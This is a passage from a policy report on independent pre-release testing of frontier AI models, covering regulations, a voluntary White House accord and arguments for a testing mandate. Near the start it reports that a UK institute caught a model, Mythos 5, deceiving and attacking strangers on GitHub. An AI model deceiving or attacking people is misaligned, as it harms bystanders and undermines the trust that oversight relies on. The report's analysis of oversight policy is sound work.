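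METR and Anthropic's contractors still examined Mythos 5.1 as outside testers, but the request excluded the UK institute, which had unusually relevant experience. Less than two months earlier, the institute had caught the previous version, Mythos 5, deceiving and attacking strangers on GitHub, and it had a simulated network on which it could have compared the two versions.

The administration reportedly reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report that US developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the administration. Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this to Reuters. The institute's December paper on monitoring supports the report, because it includes results from a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that predates the model's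 release on 9 November.

The institute regained access within about two months, but it had no legal way to speed up the process. Its working relationship with Anthropic did not outweigh a request from the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Governments that treat the same models as strategic assets have a growing reason to restrict that access.

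### Which rules require outside testing

Some promises have become legal duties or are now linked to them, but few require anyone outside the company to test a model before its release.

| Rule | Legal force | Outside testing before release | What else it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Promised for major releases within scope | A public report with each such release |
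| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Optional, by the government, for hacking ability | Nothing |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law | Required, with exceptions | A safety framework for the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Not required | A published framework, incident reports and a summary of third-party evaluators' role |
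| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Not required | A published framework and an independent audit every year |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Not among its four layers | Internal controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight |

The EU code comes closest to requiring outside testing, because developers can sign and follow it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3.5, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company can avoid this requirement by using the code's exceptions or by declining to sign, but if it doesn't sign, it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

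California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns disclosure. It lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although the SaferAI researchers point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer that has promised outside tests "as appropriate" can argue that it kept its promise by deciding that none was appropriate, a defence unavailable to a developer that has promised an outside test of every major model. The law may therefore discourage developers from making more precise promises.

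Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised. But the auditor doesn't have to test the model, and a company that fully follows a weak framework could pass the audit.

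The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September 2026, also relies on audits. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's four layers are controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

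Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement about companies' internal controls and who checks them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms more bluntly as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The administration has since made the accord more specific. On 9 October its AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards the audits are supposed to apply.

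The accord's deadlines still make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. Anyone can ask in January whether each company has an auditor, whereas Wang and colleagues needed hundreds of documents to judge whether companies had kept the earlier commitments. Whether the auditors test unreleased models will depend on the standards and the contracts.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to the depth of access it has produced. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to give evaluators as much access as Anthropic has given METR. Companies that face penalties have reason to provide exactly what the law specifies and to have lawyers review everything else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and use the same arrangements in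 several countries.

Qualified evaluators are also in short supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small group of specialists, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside a few government agencies. If a law suddenly required every large developer to hire an outside evaluator, companies might have to choose between delaying releases and paying less capable firms for superficial tests. Testing methods are also still changing, so a law that named particular tests could soon be out of date.

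The events of 2026 have strengthened a third argument, about political misuse. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports critics' fear that the administration would use a licensing system for its own political purposes. Since then, the government has forced one company to suspend its newest models, pressed another to limit a release and asked both to exclude a close ally's testers. A legal power to require tests could give officials more opportunities to act this way, especially if the tests are secret and a single official decides what the results mean.

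This last argument is a stronger objection to giving officials wide discretion than to requiring companies to let in outside testers. The administration did all this without a testing law, and the voluntary scheme did not protect the companies or the British institute.

### The case for a mandate

Voluntary testing works best with companies that are already willing. The leading developers score well above the rest on the White House commitments, but half of the 16 companies assessed showed no evidence of external red-teaming. The public needs protection from the least careful developer as much as from the most careful. Requiring all developers to test would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release for testing.

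A mandate would also change what happens after a refusal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It rates developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four and "strained" on the other two, and US regulation of AI in medical devices as adequate or strong on five. One of its criticisms in April 2026 was that no institution could make a frontier developer change, delay or withdraw a release. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic two months later shows that the US government could, but the department used export controls, not a rule that tells companies in advance which test results would stop a release.

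A law could also protect evaluators' freedom to publish. None of the 12 frameworks includes a promise not to interfere with evaluators' findings, and few evaluators have METR's standing to negotiate one. Parliament or Congress could give every qualified evaluator the right to publish its conclusions, allow only specified redactions and forbid companies to retaliate by withdrawing access.

A law could require developers to admit independent evaluators for a minimum period, with enough access to support the conclusions they are asked to reach, and still let the company decide on release without a licence. This would address much of the worry about political control, because officials would gain no power to block a model. It would disappoint anyone who thinks a sufficiently bad result should stop a release, since that requires someone with the authority to block it. The Congressional Research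 Service lists the choice between voluntary engagement and federal testing requirements among the questions for Congress, and mentions one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models.

Legislators could reduce the problem of scarce evaluators by applying the rules first to the few most capable models and raising the requirements as more organisations qualify to do the testing. If the law excused companies that found no suitable evaluator, as the EU code does, a regulator would have to check their searches, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could deliberately search where it was unlikely to find one.

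A national mandate would still have limits. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, and a country that only imports them can most easily enforce a testing requirement against companies that want to sell there. If Britain had required tests before a model went on sale there, the rule would have covered Fable 5.1 only if Anthropic was offering it to British customers. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, because Anthropic was offering that only to organisations in the United States.
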